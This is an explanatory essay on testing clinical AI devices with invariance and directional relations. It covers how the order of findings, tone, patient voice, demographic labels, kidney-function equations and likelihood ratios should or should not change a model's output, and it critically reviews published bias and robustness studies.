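The woman with the hip replacement has a temperature of 37.1 °C and takes 16 breaths a minute. A note could list these findings in either order, and the estimate must not depend on which comes first, provided that the findings are independent and their order doesn't indicate when they occurred.

In a narrative, order often shows when things happened. "She fainted and hit her head" suggests a problem with the heart or blood pressure, while "she hit her head and fainted" suggests a head injury, though neither sentence contains a date or a word such as "then". A program that shuffles sentences should therefore shuffle lists of examination findings but not the history, unless each event in the history has an explicit time. Order can also show importance, since clinicians usually start with the complaint that brought the patient in.

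The study usually cited on order and phrasing is by Hager and colleagues (2024), who tested versions of Llama 2 on 2,400 hospital cases. According to Alkaeed and colleagues, performance varied by 5% to 18% with the order of the information and by 8% to 50% with the phrasing. Llama 2 came out in 2023, so these figures are now of historical interest.

*Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) rearranged the sentences in descriptions of 202 children with suspected appendicitis, without changing the clinical facts. It tested two models released in 2026 on the rearranged descriptions. GPT-5.5 was right for 62.4% of the children and missed 19 of the 86 who had appendicitis. Claude Opus 4.7 was right for 58.4% and missed 31. Always answering "no appendicitis" would have been right for 57.4%.

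The paper concludes that the models remain sensitive to the structure of the text. Accuracy on rearranged cases can't establish this by itself, because a model may do just as badly on the original order. Establishing it requires comparing the model's answers to the original and rearranged descriptions of each child. The models did diagnose appendicitis poorly from rearranged descriptions, which matters to a hospital whatever the cause.

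### Order of answer options

Some devices choose from a fixed list of diagnoses or actions, and most benchmarks use multiple-choice questions. A device that chooses "pulmonary embolism" when it is option A must still choose it when it is option D. Testers have to compare the text of the chosen options, since the letter should change.

Answer options can be shuffled only if they make sense in any position. "None of the above" and "both A and B" do not, so moving them changes the question. Triage levels are a less obvious exception. Listing them as 3, 1, 5, 2, 4 changes none of their definitions, but no hospital would present them that way, so a failure would matter little in practice.

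Alkaeed cites a test by Guan and colleagues (2025) in which reordering the options lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 2% to 3%. As with synonyms, the number of changed answers may have been larger than the net loss.

### Added irrelevant detail

Adding "Her daughter drove her to the hospital" to a patient's notes should not change the device's estimate of her risk of deterioration. Before the test, clinicians must agree that the added detail is irrelevant to the question the device answers. They have to agree case by case, because almost any fact about a person's life is relevant to some disease. For example, keeping pigeons is irrelevant to a sprained ankle but can explain a chronic cough.

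Bolton and colleagues, cited by Alkaeed, found that adding distracting sentences reduced performance by 20% for Llama 2 7B and by 38% for Mistral, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more stable. The large drops were in small models that developers have since replaced.

Changing an administrative detail may justify a different answer. Suppose a tester changes the time of a blood test from 06:00 to 03:10 but leaves the result the same. On many wards, staff take routine samples in the early morning, so a test at 03:10 suggests that a nurse or doctor was worried enough to order one. A device trained on hospital records may have learned that patients tested at night tend to be sicker, and its higher risk estimate could well be correct.

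Clinicians may still decide that the estimate should ignore the hour. An alarm is of little use to the night staff if it only repeats what they already suspect, and the pattern may disappear if the hospital changes its routine. Until clinicians decide, changing the hour is an unspecified edit.

### Emotional or hesitant tone

A patient might write "I've had a cough for two weeks, is this normal?" or "Sorry to bother you, I was kind of wondering, I've had a cough for two weeks, is this normal?" The second is more hesitant, but both report the same cough, so the advice must be the same. This applies only if the patient is hesitant about asking, not about the symptoms.

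Hedging can also express real uncertainty. If the tablets were paracetamol, "I took two tablets" and "I think I took two tablets, maybe more" describe different situations, and a device should respond more cautiously to the second. Asking physicians to judge both versions, as *Sense and Sensitivity* did for triage, can settle whether a hedge has changed the case.

Gourabathina and colleagues created the hesitant version in *The Medium is the Message* by asking Llama-3-8B to add words such as "possibly" and "maybe" and verbs such as "think" and "suppose", and they left the placement to the model. They did not separate the two kinds of hedge, so some of the 9.8-point rise in changed advice on home care may be a reasonable response to less certain symptoms.

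The colourful version raises a similar doubt, because the instructions called for exclamations and for intensifiers such as "really" and "very", and "a very bad headache" is worse than "a bad headache". But models responding to greater severity should have advised more care. Instead, changes towards managing at home rose by 6.5 points, about half of the total increase for that question, and changes in that direction that contradicted the clinicians' own answers rose by 5.9 points. More severe symptoms cannot justify those changes, so this is the study's best evidence that tone alone can mislead a model.

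Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, reused both edits and added human readers. They gave 100 messages in each style to GPT-4, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-8B and Palmyra-Med. Thirty-six medical students answered the same three questions as the models, with three students reading each text. The researchers conclude that changes in gender and style affect models more than people.

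The conclusion depends on mutual information, which is how much the answer to one version reveals about the answer to the other. It is a doubtful measure of stability here because it also depends on how much the answers vary between patients. A reader who says "manage at home" for 40% of patients and never changes an answer between versions scores 0.97 bits, while a model that says it for 2% and is just as consistent scores only 0.14 bits. A device that gave every patient the same answer would score zero and look like the least stable of all. The models in the study almost never recommended managing at home, while the students did so far more often, so the students would probably have scored higher even if the models had ignored style completely.

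Clinicians' requests to a device also have a tone. *Prompt-Induced Output Variability and Structured-Output Integrity in Local Open Large Language Models* (Harada, 2026) compared a neutral prompt with 20 variants that differed in politeness, punctuation, urgency, length and similar features. The study tested DeepSeek-R1 14B, Gemma 3 12B and gpt-oss 20B on six invented emergencies, each told in three stages. The models had to give probabilities for ten diagnoses and eight actions.

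The probabilities for actions shifted more than those for diagnoses in all nine combinations of model and general instructions. By the last stage, the highest-priority action differed from the one under the neutral prompt in 25% to 58% of comparisons. Some of this difference is ordinary variation between runs, which the comparison does not subtract. Even so, a tester who checks only the diagnosis could miss a change in what happens to the patient.

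Harada's list of variants also includes both changes of tone and changes of instruction. Adding "please" changes only the tone and must not change the recommended action. Some other variants changed how much risk the model should tolerate, and one that stressed avoiding severe illness was the most disruptive in two of the nine combinations. A doctor who tells a junior colleague to avoid missing anything serious expects more tests. If a device recommends more tests after a similar prompt, it has followed an instruction, so the specification should treat that edit separately from politeness.

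### The patient's voice or the clinician's

"I get puffed on the stairs" and "the patient reports dyspnoea on exertion" describe the same symptom, so a triage device should return the same level for both. This requirement holds if the two accounts contain the same facts from the same source.

Rewriting a clinician's examination finding in the patient's voice can weaken the evidence. If "abdomen soft, no tenderness" becomes "my tummy feels soft and doesn't hurt when I press it", a device could reasonably ask for an examination, because the patient may not know where or how hard to press. A test that requires the same answer can therefore switch symptoms freely between voices, but it should keep examination findings in the voice of the person who made them.

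*Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) retold the same cases in a patient's distinctive voice and tested 12 open clinical language models. Accuracy fell in every model, by about ten points, and larger models did no better. Facts lost in the retelling cannot explain the whole drop, because a gap of 6.8 points remained when the researchers gave the models both the patient's account and the full clinical description for 84 of the cases. The patient versions were also in the first person and the clinical ones in the third, and the researchers do not claim that voice is the only cause.

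Larger changes of format may remove findings from a case. In MedPerturb, GPT-4 turned 100 written cases into conversations between a simulated doctor and patient, then summarised the patient's side. The students recommended managing at home over 30% more often for the summaries than for the original cases, while the models' average recommendations barely changed. The simulated patient revealed only what the simulated doctor asked about, so a summary could lack findings that were in the original. If it did, the students were right to change their advice, and the models' stability was an error rather than a sign of robustness. An evaluator can use such a pair as an invariance test only after someone has checked that the summary kept the findings.

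Developers might try to remove the problem by having the device rewrite every message in clinical language before it answers. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, this step halved the loss of accuracy. But *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) found that rephrasing clinical notes left out some medical concepts and added others. Evaluators should therefore test the rewriting step and the model together, using the patient's original words as input.

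## When may a patient's sex, race or social circumstances change the answer?

Unlike a paraphrase, an edit that changes the patient's sex, race or housing describes a different person, whom a clinician may have good reason to treat differently. Evaluators often group all such attributes as "sociodemographic" and require that none of them affect the output. This requirement is right for some attributes and outputs, but for others a device that works properly would fail the test.

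### What the attribute does in the decision

| What the attribute does | Example | Relation that usually follows |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes what is possible | Pregnancy, in a patient with abdominal pain | Directional for the diagnosis |
| Shifts how common a disease is | Age, in a patient with chest pain | Directional for the probability |
| Stands in for something unmeasured | Race, in older kidney equations | Disputed |
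| Limits which plan is feasible | Having no home | Directional for the plan |
| Does nothing | Having donated money to the hospital | Invariance |

Some diagnoses are possible only if the patient is pregnant. A 28-year-old woman with sudden pain low in her abdomen may have an ectopic pregnancy, which grows outside the womb and can cause fatal bleeding. If a tester changes the patient to a man, the device should normally drop that diagnosis. But the word "woman" is a poor guide to whether a patient could be pregnant, because a 75-year-old woman is past childbearing and a transgender man may be pregnant. To test whether the device takes pregnancy into account, a tester should change the pregnancy test result, not the patient's sex.

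Age mostly changes how common a disease is. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of 30-year-olds and 20% of 70-year-olds who come in with chest pain have heart disease, and that a certain finding triples the odds at any age. The finding then raises the younger patient's probability to about 3% and the older patient's to about 43%. A device that gave both patients the same probability would be wrong about at least one of them. Sex can also change how common a disease is. One model that van Aken and colleagues tested gave a lower probability of urinary tract disorders when the note described a man. They consider this plausible because male and female anatomy differ.

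Some attributes matter only because nobody measured the thing they stand in for. A device might use a patient's postcode as a rough guide to whether he smokes. If the notes already give his smoking history, the postcode should have much less influence, or none. A tester can check this by changing the postcode in two versions of a case, one with the smoking history and one without it.

Lacking a home, insurance or transport limits which advice a patient can follow, so it may change the answer. A patient's donations to the hospital should not affect a triage decision, although they would be relevant to a device that drafts fundraising letters.

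### One attribute, two relations

A 54-year-old man has a spreading skin infection on his lower leg. In the source case he lives with his wife, and in the edited case he sleeps in his car. The usual treatment is antibiotic tablets at home, with the leg raised, and a return visit if the redness spreads.

The diagnosis must stay the same because the signs on his leg are the same, but the discharge plan must change because a man who sleeps in a car can't keep his leg raised and may struggle to return. The directional relation should require the plan to move towards more support, such as a hospital bed or a staffed place to recover. If the device discharged him sooner because nobody was coming to collect him, its output would also change, but in the wrong direction.

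The invariance relation for the diagnosis holds for this infection but not for every illness. If the man had come in with a three-week cough, sleeping in a crowded shelter would raise the probability of tuberculosis. Clinicians therefore have to state the relation for a particular attribute, output and clinical picture, rather than set one rule for housing status in all cases.

### Strict invariance and permitted difference

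People disagree about whether a label such as race may change the output. One position is that the output must stay the same whenever the clinical facts are equal. Gandhi and Balas (2026), in *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, apply this standard to allocating scarce resources. They argue that if two patients have the same need, prognosis and expected benefit, changing a social descriptor should not change who is chosen.

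Much of the case for strict invariance is that evidence of group differences comes from hospital records, which reflect how doctors treated people as well as how ill they were. If doctors ordered fewer tests for one group, its records will contain fewer diagnoses, and a device trained on them will rate that group as healthier than it is. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a review, describes an algorithm that carried existing inequities into its predictions because its developers had used cost as a proxy. Ethnicity labels are also unreliable, since van Aken and colleagues cite earlier research in which ethnicity in clinical notes was often wrong. Strict invariance is also a rule that anyone can check, whereas if a device may weigh race "where appropriate", someone has to find out how much weight it gives race and who approved it.

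The other position allows the output to differ by sex, race or social circumstances where good evidence supports it. A record never contains all the clinical facts, so two patients with otherwise identical records can have different risks. In the United States, Black men develop prostate cancer more often than white men and die of it about twice as often. On this view, strict invariance can harm the people it is meant to protect. A device that gives a Black man the average risk for all men will tend to underestimate his risk, and he may miss a test that could have saved him.

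Suppose a device estimates that a 52-year-old white man has a 10% risk of prostate cancer, and a tester changes only his race to Black. The figures are again invented.

| Estimate after the edit | Strict invariance | Permitted difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Pass | Fail, if the specification requires a rise |
| 16% | Fail | Pass, if the evidence supports a rise of that size |
| 6% | Fail | Fail |

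If clinicians allow a rise but don't require one, an estimate of 10% passes under both positions. The fall to 6% fails under both. The two sides may also agree about what to do for the patient. If the hospital offers a blood test to every man with a risk above 5%, both versions of the patient get the test whether the estimate is 10% or 16%, so an invariance relation for the recommended action would satisfy both sides.

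The dispute is harder to settle when the device allocates something scarce. Gandhi and Balas acknowledge that some ethical theories give priority to the worst off, including people whom society has treated unjustly. A hospital that adopted such a policy might want a device to favour a disadvantaged patient whose clinical need was no greater than another patient's. Gandhi and Balas object mainly to a device that does this without a written policy.

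### How kidney specialists changed a relation

The glomerular filtration rate, or GFR, is the rate at which the kidneys filter blood. Measuring it directly requires infusing a chemical and tracking how fast it leaves in the urine, so laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when filtration falls. If two people's kidneys filter equally well but one person produces more creatinine, that person's estimated GFR will be lower.

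*Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* explains that earlier studies had found higher average creatinine in Black participants than in others with the same measured filtration rate. The standard equations therefore used a multiplier that raised the estimate for Black patients by 21.2% in the MDRD equation and by 15.9% in its successor, CKD-EPI, according to *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI*. This is a directional relation with an exact size. If a tester in 2019 changed only the patient's race from "white" to "Black", a device using CKD-EPI had to return 1.159 times its previous estimate.

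Specialists never agreed on what race was a proxy for. *The Glomerular Filtration Rate* lists it with age, sex, weight and height as a surrogate for muscle mass, while the review of clinical research attributes the difference more to culture than to biology. Race was also recorded imprecisely in the study behind the MDRD equation, where 187 of the 1,628 patients were Black. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* reports that staff assigned ethnicity without explicit criteria, probably by looking at skin colour.

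In July 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force on the use of race in estimating kidney function. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* describes how the task force compared the options over ten months on six criteria, including accuracy, ease of adoption and the consequences for care. The task force recommended that every laboratory in the United States switch immediately to a new CKD-EPI equation without race.

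That equation came from Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*. They refitted it to data from 8,254 people, 31.5% of them Black, using only creatinine, age and sex. For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 mg/dL, the old and new versions are:

- 2009: 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age, then × 1.159 if he is Black
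- 2021: 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

The table applies them to a 60-year-old man. The results are in mL per minute, adjusted for body size. An estimate that stays below 60 for three months is enough to diagnose chronic kidney disease.

| Creatinine | 2009, not Black | 2009, Black | 2021, any race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 mg/dL | 59 | 69 | 63 |
| 1.4 mg/dL | 54 | 63 | 58 |

A Black man with a creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL is above the limit under the 2009 equation but below it under the 2021 equation, so he may now receive the diagnosis. A white man at 1.3 mg/dL moves from below the limit to above it and may lose the diagnosis. Changing "white" to "Black" moved the result across the limit in both rows under the 2009 equation, but has no effect under the 2021 equation.

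The new equation is less accurate overall. Inker and colleagues checked both versions against measured filtration in another 4,050 people. The old equation, from 2009, overestimated by a median of 3.7 in Black participants and 0.5 in the others. The new one underestimates by 3.6 in Black participants and overestimates by 3.9 in the others. The typical error for Black patients is therefore about as large as before but in the opposite direction, and most of the loss in accuracy is among everyone else. *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in diabetes, also describes the 2009 equation as more accurate for people who are not Black.

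Underestimating a patient's kidney function can bring earlier treatment for kidney disease, but it can also lead a doctor to reduce or withhold a drug that the kidneys could have handled. Overestimating it can delay treatment and lead a doctor to prescribe a drug or dose that the kidneys can't handle.

In *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, Williams (2023) argues that removing race was a mistake. He cites a projection that the new formula will remove the diagnosis from 5.51 million adults who are not Black. He also points out that the old equations were designed to give Black and other patients the same treatment recommendation at the same *measured* filtration rate.

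Both sides therefore want a form of invariance. The task force's relation requires equal estimates for patients with the same creatinine, age and sex. Williams wants equal estimates, on average, for patients whose kidneys work equally well. If average creatinine differs between two groups with the same filtration rate, an equation that uses only creatinine, age and sex can't satisfy both requirements. The old equation came closer to meeting Williams's requirement. Its median errors in the two groups differed by about 3 mL per minute, compared with about 7.5 for the new equation.

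Measuring cystatin C as well as creatinine reduces the conflict. Cystatin C is a protein that the kidneys also filter, and its level depends less on muscle. Inker and colleagues found that a race-free equation using both substances was more accurate, and differed less between the groups, than race-free equations using either one alone. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a meta-analysis, pooled several equations that use both and found an average error of 1.8 in both groups, although the estimate for Black participants was imprecise. The combined equation needs a second blood test, which not every laboratory offers.

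European laboratories made the estimate invariant to race in another way. According to *CYSTATIN C*, their federation kept the 2009 equation but doesn't report separate values for Black patients, so everyone gets the estimate in the "not Black" column. The equation used this way, the American one, and a device that returned 60 for every patient would all pass a perturbation test on race. The choice between the two equations depended on measured filtration rates, which the test doesn't use.

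The equation still includes sex, so a 60-year-old woman with a creatinine of 1.3 mg/dL has an estimated filtration rate of 47, compared with 63 for a man of the same age and creatinine. The specification for a kidney device therefore needs an invariance relation for race and a directional one for sex. The systematic review's defense of this distinction is that sex and age are biological variables, while race is a sociopolitical one. That is a reason to trust sex more than race as an input, but sex partly stands in for muscle mass here, as race may have.

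### Demographic labels in hospital notes

Few published tests separate attributes in this way in advance. Van Aken and colleagues changed gender, ethnicity and age in 9,829 admission notes and ran three small language models on them. All three models had been adapted to medicine and trained to predict death and diagnoses. Their AUROCs for death were similar, from 0.826 to 0.843, but the changes affected their predictions differently.

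CORe, the model whose predictions of death varied most with gender, gave an average probability of death of 0.245 when the notes described patients as men, 0.239 as women and 0.229 as transgender. These are averages, so increases for some patients may have cancelled out decreases for others. Only seven notes in the training data mentioned that a patient was transgender. Van Aken and colleagues suspect that these patients were mostly young, so the models learned to treat the word as a sign of youth. That would be an error for an older transgender patient whose age is in the notes.

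Adding any ethnicity to the notes, whether white, African American, Hispanic or Asian, lowered the predicted risk of death in all three models, though by less than 0.01. Because the risk fell for every group, the effect is hard to explain by a medical difference between them. The models may have learned something about which patients' notes mention ethnicity.

Some of the labels were relevant, since age affects the risk of death and sex affects the risk of several of the diagnoses. The age results still contained a clear error, because the models gave a higher risk of abnormal heart rhythm at 73 than at 74. Van Aken and colleagues say they can't easily sort the results of most of the other changes into correct and incorrect, so many of their edits were unspecified in the terms used here.

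Omar and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2025) ran a much larger test on newer models. *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), a summary from Mount Sinai, the hospital group where the study was done, reports that nine language models received 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds. The models made more than 1.7 million recommendations on triage, tests, treatment and mental health assessment. They were more likely to recommend a CT or MRI scan for high-income patients, and more likely to recommend no further tests for low-income patients.

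The models also recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, according to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*. *AI health literacy* reports that they recommended mental health assessment six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups. An instruction in the prompt reduced GPT-4o's bias in only 67% of cases.

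Whether each of these differences is a failure depends on the label and the output. Income has no bearing on whether a head injury needs a scan, so the difference in scans breaks an invariance relation. If the device had to recommend a plan the patient could afford, income could change the plan, but the output should then give that reason and include a cheaper way to rule out the same injury. Homelessness can justify a lower threshold for urgent care, because a patient without a phone or a bed may be unable to watch for symptoms and return. Some LGBTQIA+ groups have higher average rates of depression, which might justify asking one more question, but hardly a sixfold increase in referrals for patients whose emergencies have nothing to do with mood. A single bias score for all 32 backgrounds would not separate justified differences from unjustified ones.

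One way to avoid the problem is to choose cases where the labels are known to be irrelevant. *Assessing Biases in Medical Decisions via Clinician and AI Chatbot Responses* (2023) used 19 cases that earlier researchers had written so that the standard of care did not depend on gender, race or socioeconomic status. In one of them, ChatGPT-4 suggested coronary artery disease for Black men, white men and white women, but not for Black women or for Hispanic patients of either sex. A tester who started with a white man and changed only his race to Black, or only his sex, would have missed the difference. The model is old, but the result is a good reason to test combinations of labels, as *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) does with sex and race in emergency triage.

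### Choosing between two patients with equal need

To try to make every label irrelevant, Gandhi and Balas told gpt-5-chat-latest, an OpenAI model, that two patients had identical clinical need, prognosis and expected benefit, then asked which should get a scarce resource. The resources in the seven scenarios included an early specialist appointment, home monitoring and financial support from a hospital foundation. The patients varied in eight attributes, which gave 8,748 possible profiles per scenario and 30,618 choices in all.

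The table shows some of the results. The odds ratio is the factor by which a label multiplies the odds of selection. The last column shows how far the label moves the probability of selection from 50%, averaged over both orders of presentation.

| Label and comparison | Odds ratio | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous, compared with white | 16.48 | +30.7 |
| Black, compared with white | 8.07 | +16.3 |
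| Asian, compared with white | 4.83 | +12.8 |
| Woman, compared with man | 2.35 | +6.8 |
| Unemployed, compared with hourly or service work | 0.68 | −2.6 |
| Aged 90, compared with 60 | 0.23 | −8.9 |
| Major donor, compared with none | 0.09 | −18.0 |
| Friend of a hospital leader, compared with no connection | 0.12 | −19.4 |
| High-status job, compared with hourly or service work | 0.06 | −19.5 |

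Hospitals have long favoured donors and well-connected patients, but the model disfavoured them. Under strict invariance, every row in the table is a failure. A policy of prioritising the worst-off might permit the results for race, but it fits the table as a whole badly, because the model ranked unemployed people below hourly workers. The result for age is no easier to justify. Some ethicists would prioritise younger patients because they have lived fewer years, but the model showed no clear preference for a 30-year-old over a 60-year-old.

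The instruction made the patients' clinical need equal but left their financial need open, so some labels were still relevant. The penalty for a high-status job was largest in the scenario about a hospital foundation's money, with an odds ratio of 0.014. An investment banker probably needs that money less than a cleaner does, and Gandhi and Balas accept that the model may have inferred financial need from the job. This explanation is much weaker for an early specialist appointment.

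The design also exaggerates the effects. Two patients with equal claims should have an equal chance, but the model had to name one and could not ask for a coin toss, so even a slight preference could decide the outcome. The order of presentation also had a large effect, and the model chose the first patient 76.6% of the time. In repeated runs of the same prompt, 92.9% of the choices agreed with the most common one, so chance alone doesn't explain the pattern. The study tested one model on one day in October 2025, and OpenAI has since released newer models.

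### When a test finds no difference

ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, advises the public on how soon to seek care. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 cases and ran each in 16 versions, which gave 960 responses. They varied the patient's race (Black or white), sex, a barrier to care such as lacking insurance or transport, and a remark from a friend or relative about the symptoms.

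Race, sex and barriers to care had no statistically significant effect. The tool advised less urgent care than the physicians had judged necessary for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients. But the data were compatible with a true rate for Black patients anywhere from about 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than for white patients. If clinicians had set a tolerance of 5 points, this result would not have shown whether the tool met it. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty when they report the numbers, but they later describe the tool as "showing resistance" to sociodemographic bias, which is more than the data can support.

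One case shows how little the test could detect. It described a 23-year-old man with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, and included his laboratory results. The tool failed to send him to the emergency department in one of eight runs when he was described as white and in four of eight when he was described as Black. If race had no effect, a gap at least that large would still arise by chance more than a quarter of the time.

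Race should have been irrelevant to how urgently this man needed care. Whether barriers to care should change the answer depends on the case. A lack of insurance doesn't make ketoacidosis less urgent, so advice to go to the emergency department must stay the same. But a patient with a possible blood clot who has no transport may be unable to come back if he gets worse, so a doctor might reasonably want to see him sooner. In the cases where two triage levels were acceptable, a change from the less urgent level to the more urgent one may therefore be good judgement, but a test that counts every change as a failure would penalise it.

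## Which findings must move the answer, and how far?

When the oxygen saturation of the woman with the hip replacement falls from 96% to 91%, her estimated risk must rise. If the relation requires only a small rise, a device that raises the estimate from 0.12 to 0.14 satisfies it, but so does one that raises it to 0.90. Clinicians often know more than the direction of the change, so they can write a stronger relation.

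| Grade | What the relation requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | The output moves the stated way | A saturation of 91% raises her risk |
| Order | Stronger evidence moves it further | 86% raises her risk more than 91% does |
| Threshold crossing | The recommended action changes | At 86%, the device recommends calling the emergency team |
| Amount | The output moves by a calculable amount | Doubling a patient's weight doubles a weight-based dose |

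A device that adds 0.05 for any abnormal saturation passes the first relation and fails the second. A device whose output rises from 0.12 to 0.14 to 0.16 passes both but never reaches 0.30, the threshold at which the hospital calls the team. The ranking of these relations is only rough, because a device that jumps to 0.35 at any abnormal saturation crosses the threshold without putting the findings in order.

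### Calculating how far a probability should move

The *odds* of a disease are the probability of having it divided by the probability of not having it. A probability of 20% is therefore odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Habibzadeh (2025), in *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, gives the formula for updating them after a finding:

- odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio
- probability = odds / (1 + odds)

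Suppose a patient has a 20% probability of a disease and a new finding has a likelihood ratio of 6. The odds rise from 0.25 to 1.5, and the probability rises to 1.5 / 2.5 = 60%. If the ratio is 0.1 instead, the odds fall to 0.025 and the probability to about 2.4%.

The same finding moves other patients by different amounts:

| Probability before | After a ratio of 6 | After a ratio of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
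| 2% | 11% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 60% | 2.4% |
| 80% | 96% | 29% |

A likelihood ratio of 6 adds 40 percentage points in the middle row but 9 in the top one, so a perfect device would fail a specification that requires a 20-point rise for every patient. Testers can avoid this by dividing the odds after the edit by the odds before it. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* calls the result an *imputed likelihood ratio* and uses it to measure how far clinicians change their estimates after a test result. For the woman with the hip replacement, a move from 0.12 to 0.19 gives an imputed ratio of 1.7.

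Chest pain is one of the few complaints with published ratios for many findings. *Bayesian Diagnosis of Occlusion Myocardial Infarction* (De Alencar, Helseth and colleagues, 2025) lists the ratios from a 2015 systematic review, *Does This Patient With Chest Pain Have Acute Coronary Syndrome?* Acute coronary syndrome means a heart attack or a threatened one. The last column applies each ratio to a patient with a 20% starting probability of the syndrome.

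| Finding | Likelihood ratio | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Pain spreads to both arms | 2.6 (1.8 to 3.7) | 39% (31% to 48%) |
| "Typical" chest pain | 1.9 (0.94 to 2.9) | 32% (19% to 42%) |
| Pain spreads to the left arm | 1.3 (1.2 to 1.4) | 25% (23% to 26%) |
| Nausea or vomiting | 0.92 to 1.1 | 19% to 22% |
| Pain gets worse on breathing in | 0.35 to 0.61 | 8% to 13% |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, and the other two rows give the spread between studies. The intervals for both arms and the left arm don't overlap, so clinicians can safely require the both-arms finding to move the estimate further than the left-arm finding. The interval for "typical" pain includes 1, so these studies don't establish whether it raises or lowers the estimate. Clinicians may still expect a rise, but they would be relying on their own judgement.

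The formula also shows which edits should cross a threshold. De Alencar and colleagues would send a patient for catheterisation, an examination of the heart's arteries, if the probability of a blocked artery exceeds 10%. Moving a patient from 5% to 10% takes a likelihood ratio of 2.1. Pain in both arms has a ratio of 2.6, so it should be enough, but pain in the left arm should not. If the true ratio for both arms is 1.8, however, the patient reaches only 9%. Starting with a patient at 7% makes the test more reliable, because a ratio of 1.8 is then enough to cross the threshold.

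Replacing one result with another moves the odds further than adding a result. On de Alencar and colleagues' figures, signs of a blocked artery on an ECG (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) multiply the odds by about 14, and their absence multiplies them by about 0.23. If the source case mentions no ECG, adding one that shows these signs should multiply the odds by about 14. If the case has a normal ECG, changing it to one that shows these signs should multiply the odds by 14 / 0.23, or about 60.

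For most devices, the formula supports a range of acceptable outputs better than a single figure. The ratios for symptoms come from studies of acute coronary syndrome in general, and de Alencar and colleagues apply them to complete blockages because they had no better ones. Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the findings are independent among patients with the disease and among those without it. Sweating and vomiting often occur together, so a device may be right to give the pair less weight than the product of their ratios.

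### Neutral and repeated findings

A device may change its output simply because the input is longer. To rule this out, a tester can add a neutral finding of about the same length as the real one and check that the output stays within tolerance. In the chest pain table, nausea would work because its ratio is close to 1, but it would not be neutral for a device that also has to consider food poisoning.

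Repeating a finding should not change the answer either. If a note records twice that the pain spreads to both arms, the second mention adds no evidence. A device that counted both mentions would make a large error. A finding with a likelihood ratio of 6 raises a patient's probability of disease from 20% to 60%, and counting it again raises it to 90%. Hospital notes often contain the same sentence several times because staff copy text from one day to the next.

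A repeated *measurement*, unlike a repeated sentence, adds evidence. A second blood test that agrees with the first makes a laboratory error less likely, and a higher second result shows that something is changing. The control is therefore a copied sentence with the same time and result.

### An exact relation for a dose

Some outputs follow from a formula, so clinicians can state the whole change in advance. Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, in *Beyond Accuracy: Counterfactual Fragility and Demographic Bias in Clinical Evaluation of LLMs*, include an exam question about the first dose of heparin, a drug that prevents blood from clotting. The question states that heparin spreads through a volume of 60 mL per kg of body weight and that the target concentration is 0.5 units per mL:

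- 50 kg: 60 × 50 × 0.5 = 1,500 units
- 100 kg: 60 × 100 × 0.5 = 3,000 units

Changing only the weight from 50 kg to 100 kg must double the dose. An answer of 2,500 units is wrong because it increases the dose without doubling it.

These figures are for an exam, and hospital protocols use different ones. A test of a real device should use the formula in the hospital's protocol, including any maximum dose. If the calculated dose exceeds that maximum for both versions of the patient, the recommended dose must stay the same.

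A tester who checks only that the dose doubles can miss a wrong formula. A device that treated pounds as kilograms would give 3,300 units to the first patient, who weighs 110 lb, and 6,600 to the second. The second dose is still double the first, but both are more than twice what they should be. Checking the doses themselves, or converting the weight from pounds to kilograms, would reveal the error.

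### Measurements that are harmful at both extremes

A relation may hold only for some inputs. *Datamorphic Testing* (2019), a paper on testing AI software, calls this restriction an *applicability condition*. If the inputs satisfy the condition, the outputs must satisfy the relation. Clinical relations need such conditions because many measurements are dangerous both when too high and when too low.

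Whether a rise in body temperature should increase the predicted risk depends on the starting temperature. Under the relation for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) in Wu and colleagues' catalogue, the risk should be higher at a temperature above 38.3 °C or below 36 °C. A rise from 37 °C to 39 °C should therefore increase the risk, but a rise from 34 °C to 36.5 °C should not, because it brings a cold patient back to normal. The expected change is best left unspecified for an edit from 35 °C to 39 °C, which replaces one abnormal temperature with another.

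The safe range for an input depends on the output. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trained a model to predict death from pneumonia and plotted the predicted risk against each measurement. Risk was low from 36 °C to 40 °C, somewhat higher below 36 °C, and much higher above 40.5 °C. A fever of 39 °C may therefore hardly change the predicted risk of death in someone who already has pneumonia, but it should raise an estimate of sepsis in a patient who had been well.

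Even when a measurement is harmful in only one direction, risk can stay flat over part of its range. In the same model, the risk of death was constant between the ages of 18 and 50, then rose, most steeply between 66 and 90. A test that requires a minimum rise in risk for ten more years of age therefore makes sense at 70 but not at 30.

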